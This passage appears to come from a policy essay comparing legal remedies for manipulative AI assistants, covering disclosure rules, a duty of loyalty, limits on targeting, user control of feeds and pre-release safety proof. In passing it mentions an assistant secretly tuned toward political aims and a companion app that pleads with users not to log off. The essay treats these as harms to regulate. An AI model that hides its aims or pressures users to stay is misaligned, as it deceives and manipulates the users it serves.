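Disclosure is the mildest alternative. Texas law requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in their treatment, normally by the first day of the service. But a label saying "this is an AI" would not help users of the secretly tuned assistant, who already know it is an AI and need to know its aims. The disclosure may also have to appear during the conversation, since warnings before or afterwards did not help users of biased writing assistants. FIRE considers some compelled disclosure unconstitutional, while Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, thinks recent Supreme Court decisions leave room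 for transparency rules. A duty to disclose political aims would be very close to the technique clause in practice, because both allow a partisan assistant only if it is open about being partisan.

A duty of loyalty would go further. Just as lawyers may not secretly work for the other side, an assistant's provider could be barred from putting its own interests ahead of the user's. This would cover the secretly tuned assistant without requiring proof of harm, and also a companion app that pleads with users not to log off. The party's bot would need an exemption, since its allegiance is no secret. The duty would not protect third parties, such as the neighbours of a user who wants help harassing them. Barthold objects that a "duty of care" for AI services amounts to a duty to censor when the product is speech. A duty of loyalty seems less open to this objection if it restricts hidden conflicts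 of interest rather than harmful ideas.

Limits on targeting would stop companies from using personal data to find a lonely or anxious person's weak points, and would also protect privacy. But they would do little to reduce persuasion across a population if tailoring adds as little as the experiments suggest, and they would not affect an assistant that gave everyone the same slanted answers.

User control suits feeds better. The Californian law switches personalisation off by default for minors and limits their default use of personalised feeds to an hour a day, unless a parent consents. A government could give adults a similar choice without the time limit. Anyone who likes the hostile feed could keep it, so the rule would protect autonomy more than social cohesion. The Meta experiments also suggest that a chronological feed might not make people less polarised.

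Finally, a law could reverse the burden of proof by requiring developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it. Participants at the Athens Roundtable proposed this for AI products aimed at children, similar to the rules for medicines. The test would be very hard to meet for political influence, because ruling out a shift as small as 1 point on a single issue would take an experiment that only the largest companies could afford. American courts would also probably see a requirement for advance approval as a licence to speak. A more limited version would shift the burden to the company only if the regulator found an undisclosed political instruction or the company refused to hand over its records. The company would then have to explain itself, which is reasonable because it has evidence that the public lacks.
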